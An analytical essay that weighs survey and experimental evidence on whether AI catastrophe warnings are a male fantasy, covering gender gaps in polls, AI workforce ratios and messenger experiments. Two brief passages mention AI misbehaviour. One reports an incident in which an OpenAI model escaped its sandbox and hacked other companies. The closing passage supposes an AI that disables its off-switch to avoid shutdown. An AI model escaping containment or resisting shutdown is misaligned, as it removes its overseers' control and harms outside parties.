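| Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Not compared |
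| Likelihood of extinction from AI | Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Not public |

The gender gap is probably smaller for questions about catastrophe than for questions about AI in general. AIPI's poll is the most direct evidence for this, since the same people answered both kinds of question, and the informal reading of YouGov's large survey also supports it. In the study of AI anxiety, women scored slightly higher than men on fear of a "cybernetic revolt", which is weak evidence against it.

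Whether the gap disappears or reverses is much less certain. The questions on which men showed more concern than women either limited how many causes people could name or combined AI with nuclear weapons. The main evidence that men and women judge extinction equally likely is that Rethink Priorities didn't mention a difference. A reasonable guess is that belief in extinction from AI differs between men and women by no more than a few points, in either direction.

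Women's greater worry about AI is hard to use as a refutation of the claim that catastrophe stories are a male fantasy, because the large gender gap doesn't seem to extend to the catastrophe in those stories. The defender of the claim who said that women were mostly worried about something else made the more accurate prediction. The evidence also fits the explanation based on attitudes to risk, which doesn't require women to think extinction more likely. But it provides little support for the claim that the stories appeal especially to men, since nothing here shows that men in general are much more convinced of the danger than women.

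### A survey that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question with a fairly simple survey of a random sample. They would ask everyone how concerned they were about AI in general, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how concerned they were about that possibility. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would estimate the likelihood first, so the researchers could check whether expressing concern changes people's estimates.

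The likelihood question should ask for a percentage, allow "not sure", and then ask unsure people for their best guess. The researchers should publish the whole distribution for each sex, not only an average. They should also ask how likely AI is to surpass human intelligence, and how likely extinction is if it does. These answers would show whether women's doubts about superhuman AI lower their overall estimates of extinction, or whether women offset those doubts by rating extinction as more likely if AI does surpass human intelligence.

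To separate views about AI from general caution, the survey should include the same likelihood and concern questions about nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. People would rate each threat separately and could call any number of them likely. If women gave higher figures than men for all four threats, the explanation would probably have little to do with AI. If women gave lower figures than men only for AI, that would be the best survey evidence so far that AI catastrophe stories convince men more.

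If about a quarter of people think extinction likely and the true gender gap is 4 points, researchers would need about 1,840 men and 1,840 women in a simple random sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With the design effect of 1.67 that Annenberg reported, they would need about 6,100 people in total. They should also announce the comparison between men and women in advance, so that nobody could pick it out afterwards from dozens of others.

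Existing data could provide part of the answer sooner. YouGov published tables by gender for the Yahoo poll, and The Argument has a breakdown for its subscribers. Neither poll is large enough to reliably detect a 4-point gap, but a 10-point gap in extinction belief would probably show up in both.

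## Whether the people who build AI and warn about it are unusually male

Even an ideal survey of the public couldn't show who tells AI catastrophe stories. Some critics say that men do, and the names in the newspapers suggest they are mostly right. But most people who work on AI are men, so if the warnings come largely from inside the field, we should expect men to issue most of them whatever their reasons. We therefore have to compare the share of men among the people who warn with the share in the group they come from.

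### What to compare the warners with

In a hypothetical field of 750 men and 250 women, 80 of the men and 20 of the women publicly warn that AI could escape human control. That is about 10.7% of the men and 8% of the women, so a man in the field is about 1.3 times as likely as a woman to warn. A critic who compares the same 100 people with the general public, which is about half female, would conclude that men are four times as likely to warn.

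Both figures come from one formula, which divides the number of men per woman among the warners by the number of men per woman in the comparison group:

- compared with the field: (80 / 20) ÷ (750 / 250) ≈ 1.3
- compared with the public: (80 / 20) ÷ (1 / 1) = 4

A result of 1 means that men and women warn at the same rate. Most of the fourfold difference in this example comes from the field having three men for every woman, a ratio that would also hold among the people in it who give no warnings.

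The critic may object that comparing warners with their own field hides part of what she wants to explain. If a preoccupation with power both draws men into AI and makes them afraid of it, the field and the warnings are male for the same reason. The objection is fair, but it changes the theory, which now has to cover the 670 men in the example who work on AI and don't warn anyone. It becomes a theory about why men build AI, and something else must explain why a few of them are alarmed.

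The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If the hundred warners were a random sample from a larger group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2. A handful of famous names is too few to show whether a group is slightly more or slightly less male than its field.

### Women's share of the AI workforce

Most of the recent figures come from LinkedIn, where people post their job histories. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) collects many of them, including estimates from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field. World Economic Forum (2025) gives LinkedIn's count of people who list AI engineering skills, and Carrier Management (2026) covers LinkedIn's analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports on new hires in the United States. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity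 Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) counts the people who wrote 15,337 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots.

| Group | Women (%) | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals in the US | 34.3 | 2025 | WomenTech Network |
| AI professionals worldwide | 30.5 | 2024 | WomenTech Network |
| People listing AI engineering skills | 29.4 | 2025 | World Economic Forum |
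| AI roles at AI companies | 27 | 2026 | Carrier Management |
| New hires to AI roles in the US | 26 | 2025 | Axios |
| First authors of language-processing papers | 23.2 | Several years | *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* |
| "Members of technical staff" | 19 | May 2026 | WomenTech Network |
| New AI doctorates in the US | 17.3 | 2024 | WomenTech Network |
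| Executives at AI companies | 13 | 2026 | Carrier Management |

The broadest definitions produce the highest shares of women. An "AI professional" on LinkedIn may be an analyst at a bank, while "member of technical staff" is a title that AI laboratories often give to the people who design and train their systems. Other employers use the title too, but it is probably the closest of these categories to the people the critics have in mind. UNESCO's figure for technical employees at major machine-learning companies, which combines several years, is similar at 20%. Its often-quoted figure of 12% for AI researchers is an older estimate and, judging by the counts of authors, probably too low for the field now.

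The proportion of women also falls with seniority. According to Cox, a journalist, women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies and 27% of all AI jobs there, but only 13% of executive posts, compared with about 19% outside the AI industry. On language-processing papers, women are 21.7% of last authors, who are usually the senior researchers.

AI work in general seems to have become less male while one of its most influential jobs, "member of technical staff", became more so. Women made up 23.5% of people listing AI engineering skills in 2018 and 29.4% in 2025. Their share of "member of technical staff" jobs fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026, and men took 82% of the new jobs with that title in the United States in 2025.

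LinkedIn's data depend on who has a profile and what they choose to put in it, so a difference of two or three points between groups may mean little. But the male majority also appears in figures for AI authors and inventors from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), in which no country comes close to equal numbers. Women's shares in Saudi Arabia (32.3%), Australia (30.1%) and Canada (29.6%) are among the higher ones.

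### Who works on preventing catastrophe

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and online forums that try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It has no membership list, so nobody knows how many of its members are women. The nearest thing to a census is a regular survey of effective altruists, many of whom consider AI one of the world's most important problems. In 2024, 68.8% of its 2,078 respondents were men, 26.3% were women and 4% were non-binary.

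These respondents volunteered, and the researchers who ran the survey suspect that people on the edges of the movement were less likely to take part. Event registrations offer a rough check, because everyone who attends has to register. At effective altruism events in about 2020 and 2021, women and non-binary people made up between 32% and 40% of attendees, a little more than the roughly 30% in the movement's surveys. Organisers may have tried to balance attendance, so the share in the whole movement could be lower than at events. The movement is probably about two-thirds male or somewhat more.

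Effective altruists are only a stand-in for people who warn about AI. Some of them work on malaria or farm animals, and plenty of AI safety researchers don't belong to the movement. The survey does show, though, that the sex ratio depends on the kind of work. Research was the main career strategy of 20.2% of men and 14% of women, while communication was the strategy of 4.1% of men and 7.5% of women. Among a thousand respondents, that works out at:

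- research: about 139 men and 37 women, or 79% men
- communication: about 28 men and 20 women, or 59% men

These figures cover every cause and include few people in communication. If AI safety follows the same pattern, a critic will find a much more male group by counting the people who write technical papers than by counting the people employed to explain those papers to the public.

Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, show a similar division. Among 719 applicants in 2024 who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, leaned most towards men, and interest in AI governance, which deals with laws, institutions and company policies, leaned most towards women. Somebody proposing an international treaty may be as worried about catastrophe as somebody examining a network, so counting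 only engineers leaves out part of the community.

Men could still be the ones who put AI on the agenda of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* used the same 2024 survey and found that demographic traits made only a limited difference to how people rated causes. Women and non-binary respondents tended to give higher ratings to climate change, mental health and global poverty. People's engagement in the movement predicted their priorities far better than demographics did, and the highly engaged rated AI risks higher than everyone else did. However, the survey covered people who had already joined, and women who thought the movement too preoccupied with AI may have stayed away.

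### How the comparison changes the result

The survey found about 2.6 men for every woman among effective altruists, and the estimate for those pursuing research is about 3.8. The table divides these figures by the number of men per woman in several comparison groups. A result above 1 means the effective altruists are more male than the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Men per woman | All effective altruists | Those pursuing research |
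|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| AI professionals in the US | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| AI professionals worldwide | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| AI roles at AI companies | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First authors of language-processing papers | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| "Members of technical staff" | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The ratios compare how male two groups are. They don't measure anyone's chance of becoming a warner, because effective altruists aren't a subset of any of these groups except the public. For people who do research, published authors are probably the fairest comparison, and the ratio there is 1.1, which is indistinguishable from no difference given how rough the inputs are. A critic who prefers the broader category of AI professionals can say the researchers are somewhat more male than their field, but that excess is about half the excess over the public.

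Seniority also affects who becomes a famous warner. Newspapers quote Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman because they are senior, and few women hold posts like theirs. If 85% of well-known warners were men, the group would be about 2.5 times as male as expected by this measure when compared with AI professionals worldwide. Compared with executives at AI companies, the ratio would be about 0.85, so women would be slightly over-represented among the warners.

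A better test would match each person who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction with someone of the same seniority, in the same kind of job, who did not sign. If the signatories were clearly more male than their matches, the authorship claim would be true in a sense that the make-up of the field couldn't explain.

### Whether the optimists are less male

If being male explains why people warn about AI, men should make up a smaller share of those who promise that AI will bring abundance, or who dismiss the danger, than of those who warn about it. The best available evidence is a survey of specialists in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers emailed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 who lived in the United States. Of the 1,013 who answered between August and October 2024, 74% were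 men and 21% were women.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Only 12% of the men expected a negative effect, compared with 23% of the women. Multiplying these shares by the number of respondents shows who the optimists and pessimists were:

- optimists: about 472 men and 77 women, or 86% men
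- pessimists: about 90 men and 49 women, or 65% men

Men made up 78% of everyone in the sample who identified as a man or a woman, so they were overrepresented among the optimists and underrepresented among the pessimists. By the measure used above, male experts were 1.75 times as likely as female experts to be optimists and about half as likely to be pessimists.

The executives who sell AI are about as male as these optimists. One expert whom Pew interviewed at length complained that the people investing in and excited about AI were mainly straight white men or men of colour. A theory that men are drawn to alarming stories about AI does not easily explain why most men in the field are cheerful about it.

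Kielos-Marçal's version faces less difficulty because it also covers the enthusiasts. But maleness can't explain why some men became "doomers" and others "boomers". To explain the warnings, she would need another factor, such as what the men who give them have read or how they earn their living.

Pessimists in Pew's survey are also a different group from the people who tell AI catastrophe stories. An expert who expects AI to damage elections and schools would count as a pessimist, but she may regard talk of extinction as a distraction, as Kate Crawford does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still answer that the most likely effect is positive. People who dismiss the catastrophe are therefore a mixture of enthusiasts, who are mostly men, and critics of AI's present harms, including the women who wrote the essays about male fantasy. Pew's figures can't be used to separate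 the enthusiasts from the critics.

### Men and women inside the field

Male experts were also more positive about AI than female experts on other questions. Among the men, 53% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 11% were more concerned than excited, compared with 30% and 24% of the women. Men were more likely to expect that they would benefit personally (81% against 64%) and that they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them (58% against 30%).

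The gap between male and female experts on AI's effect on the country was 27 percentage points. In Pew's survey of the public that August, it was 10 points, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive effect. The expert gap is wider partly because the same difference in attitude produces a larger gap when answers are near 50% than when they are near the bottom of the scale. If we again assume that attitudes follow a bell curve, and that male and female experts differ as much as men and women in the public do, we would expect a gap of about 16 points among experts, which is well below the actual 27.

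That gap probably isn't due to women knowing less about AI, because every respondent had presented or published at an AI conference. Where the experts work doesn't seem to explain much of it either. Among those at private companies, 63% were optimistic, compared with 55% at universities. Even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university, that 8-point difference would leave most of the 27-point gap unexplained.

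The subject they work on might explain more. Pew's list of conferences included industry fairs about data and finance, and meetings on fairness, accountability and ethics. If women were more common at the ethics meetings, the survey may have compared people who study AI's failures with people who build it. That would mean the women weren't less optimistic because they were women. They could still be right, and their views could have led them to their subject as well as resulted from it.

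Only about 213 women took part, so the margin of error is roughly 6 points for their answers and 7 points for the gap in optimism. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap in optimism, which is 27 points. The gap in pessimism is less certain, at 11 points with a margin of about 6, so the estimate that 65% of pessimists are men is also rough.

Non-response is a bigger concern, because only 12% of the experts on the list answered. Pew did not weight the results, since there are no reliable figures on AI experts as a whole, and it cautions that the results represent only those who responded. If alarmed women and enthusiastic men were the most likely to answer, the real gap would be smaller. Pew also did not design the survey to estimate how many AI experts are women, so the 21% shouldn't replace the workforce figures.

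None of these questions was about extinction. The closest was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, which 20% of experts and 35% of the public considered extremely or very likely. Major harm could mean a wave of fatal accidents or human extinction. The gender gap among experts could shrink on a question about extinction, as it seems to among the public. A survey would need to ask specialists about extinction to show whether women in the field are more alarmed about catastrophe or only less hopeful about AI's other effects.

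### Who decides which dangers count

A critic can accept all these numbers and still think the male majority matters. She could argue that people in a field choose which dangers to study, fund and describe to ministers, and that men may dominate those choices even if they are no more alarmed than their female colleagues.

A field's sex ratio could affect which problems get funded even if men and women agree on the facts. Suppose everyone in a field agrees on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how often it discriminates against job applicants, but 60% of the men and 40% of the women would give the next grant to work on catastrophe. If the field is 80% male, catastrophe wins the vote by 56% to 44%. If the field is half female, the vote is tied. A survey that asked only for risk estimates would find no difference between the men and the women.

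Pew's survey of AI experts gives the critic some support. Three-quarters of the experts thought that people who design AI take men's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so about women's. Women experts were also more likely than men to think designers took poor account of Black adults' views, by 69% to 48%. If women see problems that men overlook, a field with few women may well miss them. Sarah Steinberg of LinkedIn warns that AI could develop "without the perspectives and talent of half the workforce".

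Adding women may change the field less than the critic hopes. If half of Pew's experts had been women, and the additional women had answered like those already surveyed, the share expecting a positive effect would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, and the share expecting a negative effect would have risen from 15% to between 17% and 18%. Such a field would be slightly more pessimistic about AI, contrary to the expectation that women would calm it down, but it might worry about different things.

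The experts also don't seem to neglect bias in AI's decisions, the harm that critics most often accuse them of neglecting. It highly concerned 55% of them, the same share as among the public. They were much less concerned than the public about job losses (25% against 56%) and about people losing touch with each other (37% against 57%). The experts' sex could explain those differences, but their education, income and comfortable position in the labour market are at least as likely to explain them.

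Executives and funders decide what a laboratory builds and which risks it pays people to investigate, so the opinions of others in the field may not matter much. Women's 13% share of executive posts is therefore more relevant to who holds that power than their 30% share of the profession. But for most of the past decade, the same executives have also chosen to build more capable systems as fast as they could. If the outlook of powerful men explains why the field talks about catastrophe, it also has to explain why the field has put so much more money into the technology than into preventing catastrophe.

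The critic could test her reply by looking at decisions instead of opinions. For example, she could check whether funding bodies whose committees gained or lost women over several years also changed the share of grants they gave to work on catastrophe, compared with similar bodies whose membership stayed the same. If that share consistently fell after women joined, it would suggest that men had been setting the agenda. It would not show whether the earlier or later committees better judged which danger was more urgent.

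## What the findings can and cannot show about the claim

Most findings about men, women and AI bear on only one or two of the four claims in the male-fantasy thesis. Grant records, for example, might show who sets the field's agenda, but they couldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

### Who tells the stories and what is in them

Opinion polls are almost no help with the authorship claim, which depends on who tells the stories. Men evidently tell most AI catastrophe stories, so the claim is true as a description. It is much weaker as an explanation, because rough figures suggest that the share of men among researchers who work on catastrophe is about the same as among published authors in their field.

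Polls are evidence about the content claim only if we also assume that women find a story built on masculine ideas of power less believable than men do. If women turned out to believe the story as readily as men, a critic could keep the content claim and drop the assumption, which is not very secure because women watch the same films as men.

Those films do seem to shape how people picture AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a consultancy's memo on focus groups it held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the second round, participants heard how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (its sealed-off test environment) and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. In response, they mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had mentioned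 Hollywood, which may have prompted some of these references. Still, the response fits Kielos-Marçal's view that science fiction came first and people's ideas of AI followed. But the participants were using the films to make sense of something that had happened, so an idea that comes from fiction can still apply to real events.

### What the polls do to the appeal claim

Surveys can test only the appeal claim, which is that the stories convince men more than women. How much a survey result should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

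All the probabilities in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that someone thinks the appeal claim is as likely to be true as false. She then learns that women worry about extinction from AI at least as much as men do. She gives that result a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true. It isn't zero, because many women may answer like Carla, the invented receptionist, who was somewhat concerned about extinction but thought it very unlikely. If the claim is false, she gives the result a probability of 0.7, since a sample might put men ahead by luck. Her confidence in the claim should then fall from 50% to:

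0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22%

If she had learned only that women worry more about AI in general, she might give the result a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.75 if it is false. Her confidence would fall to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 44%

The second result is weak evidence because women worry more than men about most hazards. Let *g* be the probability that this tendency would produce a gender gap on AI by itself. If it would, pollsters will find the gap whether or not the stories appeal mainly to men. If it wouldn't, suppose pollsters find a gap with probability 0.2 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false. Setting *g* at 0.5 gives the figures of 0.6 and 0.75, and a higher *g* brings the ratio between them closer to 1.

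| *g* | Probability of a gap if the claim is true | Probability of a gap if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 49% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the 1994 survey of environmental hazards found a gender gap on every item it listed.

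Adding more polls doesn't help much either. Ten independent polls with a ratio of 0.8 each would lower the claim's probability to about 10%. But if a single tendency lies behind all the polls, they aren't independent, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

The survey evidence about extinction consists of an informal reading of one large YouGov poll and a report that doesn't mention a gender difference. Better surveys would be much stronger evidence. Both findings would probably look the same even if men were a few points more convinced than women. If we put the probability of these findings at 0.5 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, the probability of the claim falls to about 38%, not 22%, which seems a fairer reflection of what is known.

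Polls also can't show which stories respondents have heard. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis that avoided this problem by supplying the stories. She asked 500 American and Dutch adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Each participant then watched a video or read an article about the danger and answered again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

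Women's estimates rose more than men's, apparently by 4.3 percentage points. If half the participants were women, women's estimates rose by about 9 points and men's by less than 5. The material included a video of Elon Musk's "last warning" and two items about Stephen Hawking's fears, which are the kind of story the critics mean. If such stories appealed especially to men, we should expect men's estimates to have risen more.

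The study has no control group, so some participants may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The summary also doesn't give separate starting figures for men and women. If the men started higher, the women may just have caught up. The study is still moderate evidence against the appeal claim, and arguably better evidence than any of the polls on general concern.

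A story can also convince people without making them want to do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Of six themes, existential risk scored lowest and jobs highest. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but the results section puts it last or second-last in most groups and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

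These results don't suggest that catastrophe stories move large numbers of men to act. They are weak evidence about how the sexes differ, though, because the format measures only how compelling each message is relative to the others. Women were especially responsive to messages about children, and each time a woman picked one of those as the most compelling, she passed over the other messages on the screen. Women's scores for existential risk could therefore be lower than men's even if both found extinction equally plausible.

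### Superintelligence as the fantasy

A critic who finds this evidence discouraging can argue for a better version of the thesis, that the male fantasy is superintelligence itself, whether men long for it or dread it. This is close to Kielos-Marçal's own view, since she faults enthusiasts as well as people who are alarmed.

Several findings support the new version of the thesis. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), which found optimism about AI concentrated among men and the better-off. In an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. The new version predicts both results, while neither particularly supports the original thesis.

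How strongly the findings support the claim depends on what else could explain men's optimism about AI. Men are more positive about technology in general, so they might expect more from AI without having any special feeling about superintelligence. In most surveys, a man who is glad to have software write his emails counts as an optimist about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in a good economic position like AI because they see it as part of a system that already works for them, which could also explain many men's optimism.

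Women's doubt about superhuman AI is the better evidence, because it concerns the fantasy directly. But Rethink Priorities also found that older adults were more doubtful than younger ones "by a substantial margin". By the same reasoning, superintelligence would be a fantasy of the young. Perhaps it is both, but then age is another possible explanation besides masculinity. If the probability of women's doubt is 0.8 when the new version is true and 0.6 when it is false (illustrative numbers again), someone who thought the new version had a 50% chance of being true should raise that to about 57%.

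There is also a danger of making the thesis too accommodating. If a hopeful man and a frightened man both confirm it, the critic has to say in advance what would count against it. At least three results could:

- Men are more confident than women, by the same margin, about speculative technologies that involve no powerful mind, such as fusion power. The gap would then be about technology and not about superintelligence.
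- Women who know as much about AI as men do are just as likely to expect it to surpass people. Men's greater expectation would then have more to do with what they have read than with a wish.
- Men and women change their forecasts by similar amounts when they see the same evidence about AI's progress, including evidence that progress is slowing. People who hold a belief because it gratifies them should be slow to give it up.

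The third test would reveal the most, but it would be the hardest to run well, since men and women may start from different forecasts. A simpler check would be to repeat the 2023 question, because AI has improved a great deal since then. If women no longer express more doubt than men, this version of the claim would lose its best evidence.

The new version may bear on the danger of AI, depending on what the critic means by "fantasy". If she means that superintelligence is impossible, and so that the stories relying on it are false, she is making an important claim about the world. But she needs evidence about machines to support it, because neither women's doubt nor men's confidence is evidence about whether superintelligence can or will be built.

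If she means only that men want superintelligence, her argument is a reason to take the possibility more seriously. Kielos-Marçal notes that writers imagined tanks, submarines and the internet before anyone built them. Wanting a machine doesn't make it possible, but it does lead people to try to build it, and some of these men run companies with the money to try. Anyone who thinks they are pursuing superintelligence for bad reasons has more reason to ask what would happen if they succeeded.

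### The argument from origins

The truth claim is that the origin of AI catastrophe stories is a reason not to believe them. Treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. If a man who hates his neighbour says that the neighbour's chimney is on fire, his hatred may explain why he was watching the chimney, but the chimney may still be on fire.

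The critic can fairly reply that an unreliable origin can remove a reason for holding a belief, even though it doesn't make the belief false. If a man announces a fire every evening, whether or not there is smoke, his announcement gives nobody a reason to call the fire brigade.

Likelihood ratios show how much this reply should change an estimate of the risk. Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then hear a famous technologist warn of one. If he would give the warning with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 16%. If a critic then persuades you that the technologist is projecting his own wish for domination and would have given the warning with probability 0.5 either way, the ratio becomes 1 and your estimate returns to 10%. To get it below 10%, the critic would have to show that the technologist is *less*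 likely to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't, and none of the essays argues that.

This reply still matters for many people. Someone who can't judge the technical arguments may believe in the danger mainly because famous men do, and she should believe in it less if their warnings are worthless as evidence. But to show that the warnings are worthless, a critic would have to show that these men would have given them whatever the evidence. Pointing out that the men are rich and competitive isn't enough. Most men in the field give no such warning, though many of them share the same ambitions.

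The reply also has no bearing on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious told participants to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious dropped the three names from the script and described the Hugging Face incident. Participants who had treated future dangers as conjecture now found them plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and the memo doesn't say how many people took part, so the size of the effect is unknown.

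A theory about the psychology of Musk, Altman and Amodei would be a relevant objection to the first script but not to the second, because the incident happened regardless of what those men secretly want. The sensible objection to the second script is that a model that hacks a company is still far from one that kills everyone. Critics and believers can debate how far without discussing masculinity.

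Anyone who discounts warnings about AI because of who makes them should discount reassurances for the same reason. A man who sells AI has an obvious motive for calling it safe, and arguably a simpler one than the projection attributed to men who warn about it. If we ignored everyone with a motive, we would exclude most of the well-known people on both sides and have to judge the risk by examining the AI systems themselves.

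People who cite women's worry against the thesis can't use it to show that the danger is real, either. In the 1994 survey, the gender gap was about as wide for false alarms such as power lines as for real dangers such as suntanning. Magistro, a co-author of the PNAS Nexus study, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that "we're not arguing whether AI is good or bad".

Public worry can be evidence of a danger when people have experienced it themselves. If women in a town report more fake sexual images of themselves every year, their fear of deepfakes is a reason to think deepfakes are a problem there. But nobody has experienced human extinction. A receptionist who fears it relies on the same films, articles and famous men as everyone else, so treating her fear as separate confirmation would count the same warnings twice.

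### Changing the messenger

Women have heard about AI catastrophe mostly from men, and we don't yet know whether they would find the story more or less convincing from a woman. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning from a man, the same warning from a woman, or something unrelated. The man and woman would have identical credentials and differ only in name and photograph. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction from AI.

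The experiment would need about 2,200 people across the male-messenger and female-messenger groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them, if estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Testing whether the messenger's sex matters 3 points more to women than to men would take four times as many people, about 8,700.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI catastrophe when it comes from a woman rather than a man. The closest large experiment is about economics. In *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, Sievertsen and Smith (2024) asked 3,027 Americans for their views on ten policy statements. Beside each statement, respondents saw one economist's opinion, with a name, a photograph and a leading university. The researchers paired every female economist's opinion with an identical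 one from a man, so only the person giving it differed.

Respondents gave the same answer as a male expert 33.5% of the time, and were 1.1 percentage points more likely to match a female expert. Many of those matches would have happened anyway, so Sievertsen and Smith also measured how far an expert's opinion shifted the public's. The shift was about 20% larger when the expert was a woman. The respondent's gender made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that women discount a message because men deliver it, though findings about economics may not apply to AI. The female experts' advantage disappeared among Republicans and people aged 65 or over.

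One of the ten statements was about AI, but it was a prediction of faster income growth, not of danger. The women were also exceptional, since only seven of the 43 American-based economists on their panel were female. In the journal version, Sievertsen and Smith report that the difference between male and female experts disappeared when they removed the university and the title of professor. A female professor of computer science might therefore have an advantage an unknown female activist would lack.

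*The impact of authorship and AI attitude* is closer in subject but much smaller. Its 219 participants read a technical text about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after being told that the author was a man, a woman, or an AI presented as male or female. The author's gender made no difference to how competent the author seemed, but readers who were sceptical of AI found the text more credible when the author was male. Each group had only about 55 people, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The text was also a technical explanation rather than a warning, so the findings may not apply to warnings about AI.

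Experiments on other subjects disagree about the messenger's gender:

- Liu, in *Gendered Science Communication*, found male and female speakers about equally effective at changing 645 people's beliefs about climate change.
- Hubner and Bullock, in *Why Science Should Have a Female Face*, found that messages from female scientists raised trust in science, partly because people liked the women more.
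- *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* reports that people working on a joint decision accepted less influence from women than from men.

Race also matters, because the complaint about AI's messengers was about "nerdy white men", not men in general. Eom, Molder and colleagues (2025), in *Race and gender biases persist in public perceptions of scientists' credibility*, found that Black female scientists had more difficulty than their peers coming across as warm and competent. An experiment that used only white faces could miss this.

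Researchers also have to separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of how they speak. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes a way to do this, in which AI agents phoned 4,300 people and argued about politics from the same prompt, with a male or female voice chosen at random. For warnings about AI, recorded human speakers reading one script would probably be better, because using an AI agent would add a complication.

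Even a perfect experiment on messengers would not test the claim about content, but varying the story as well would help. Half the participants could read about a machine that wants to rule, and the other half about one that disables its off-switch because being shut down would stop it from making paperclips. If men were more convinced than women by the first story and equally convinced by the second, the critics would be right that killer-robot stories appeal more to men, but wrong to extend that claim to the version that AI safety researchers defend.
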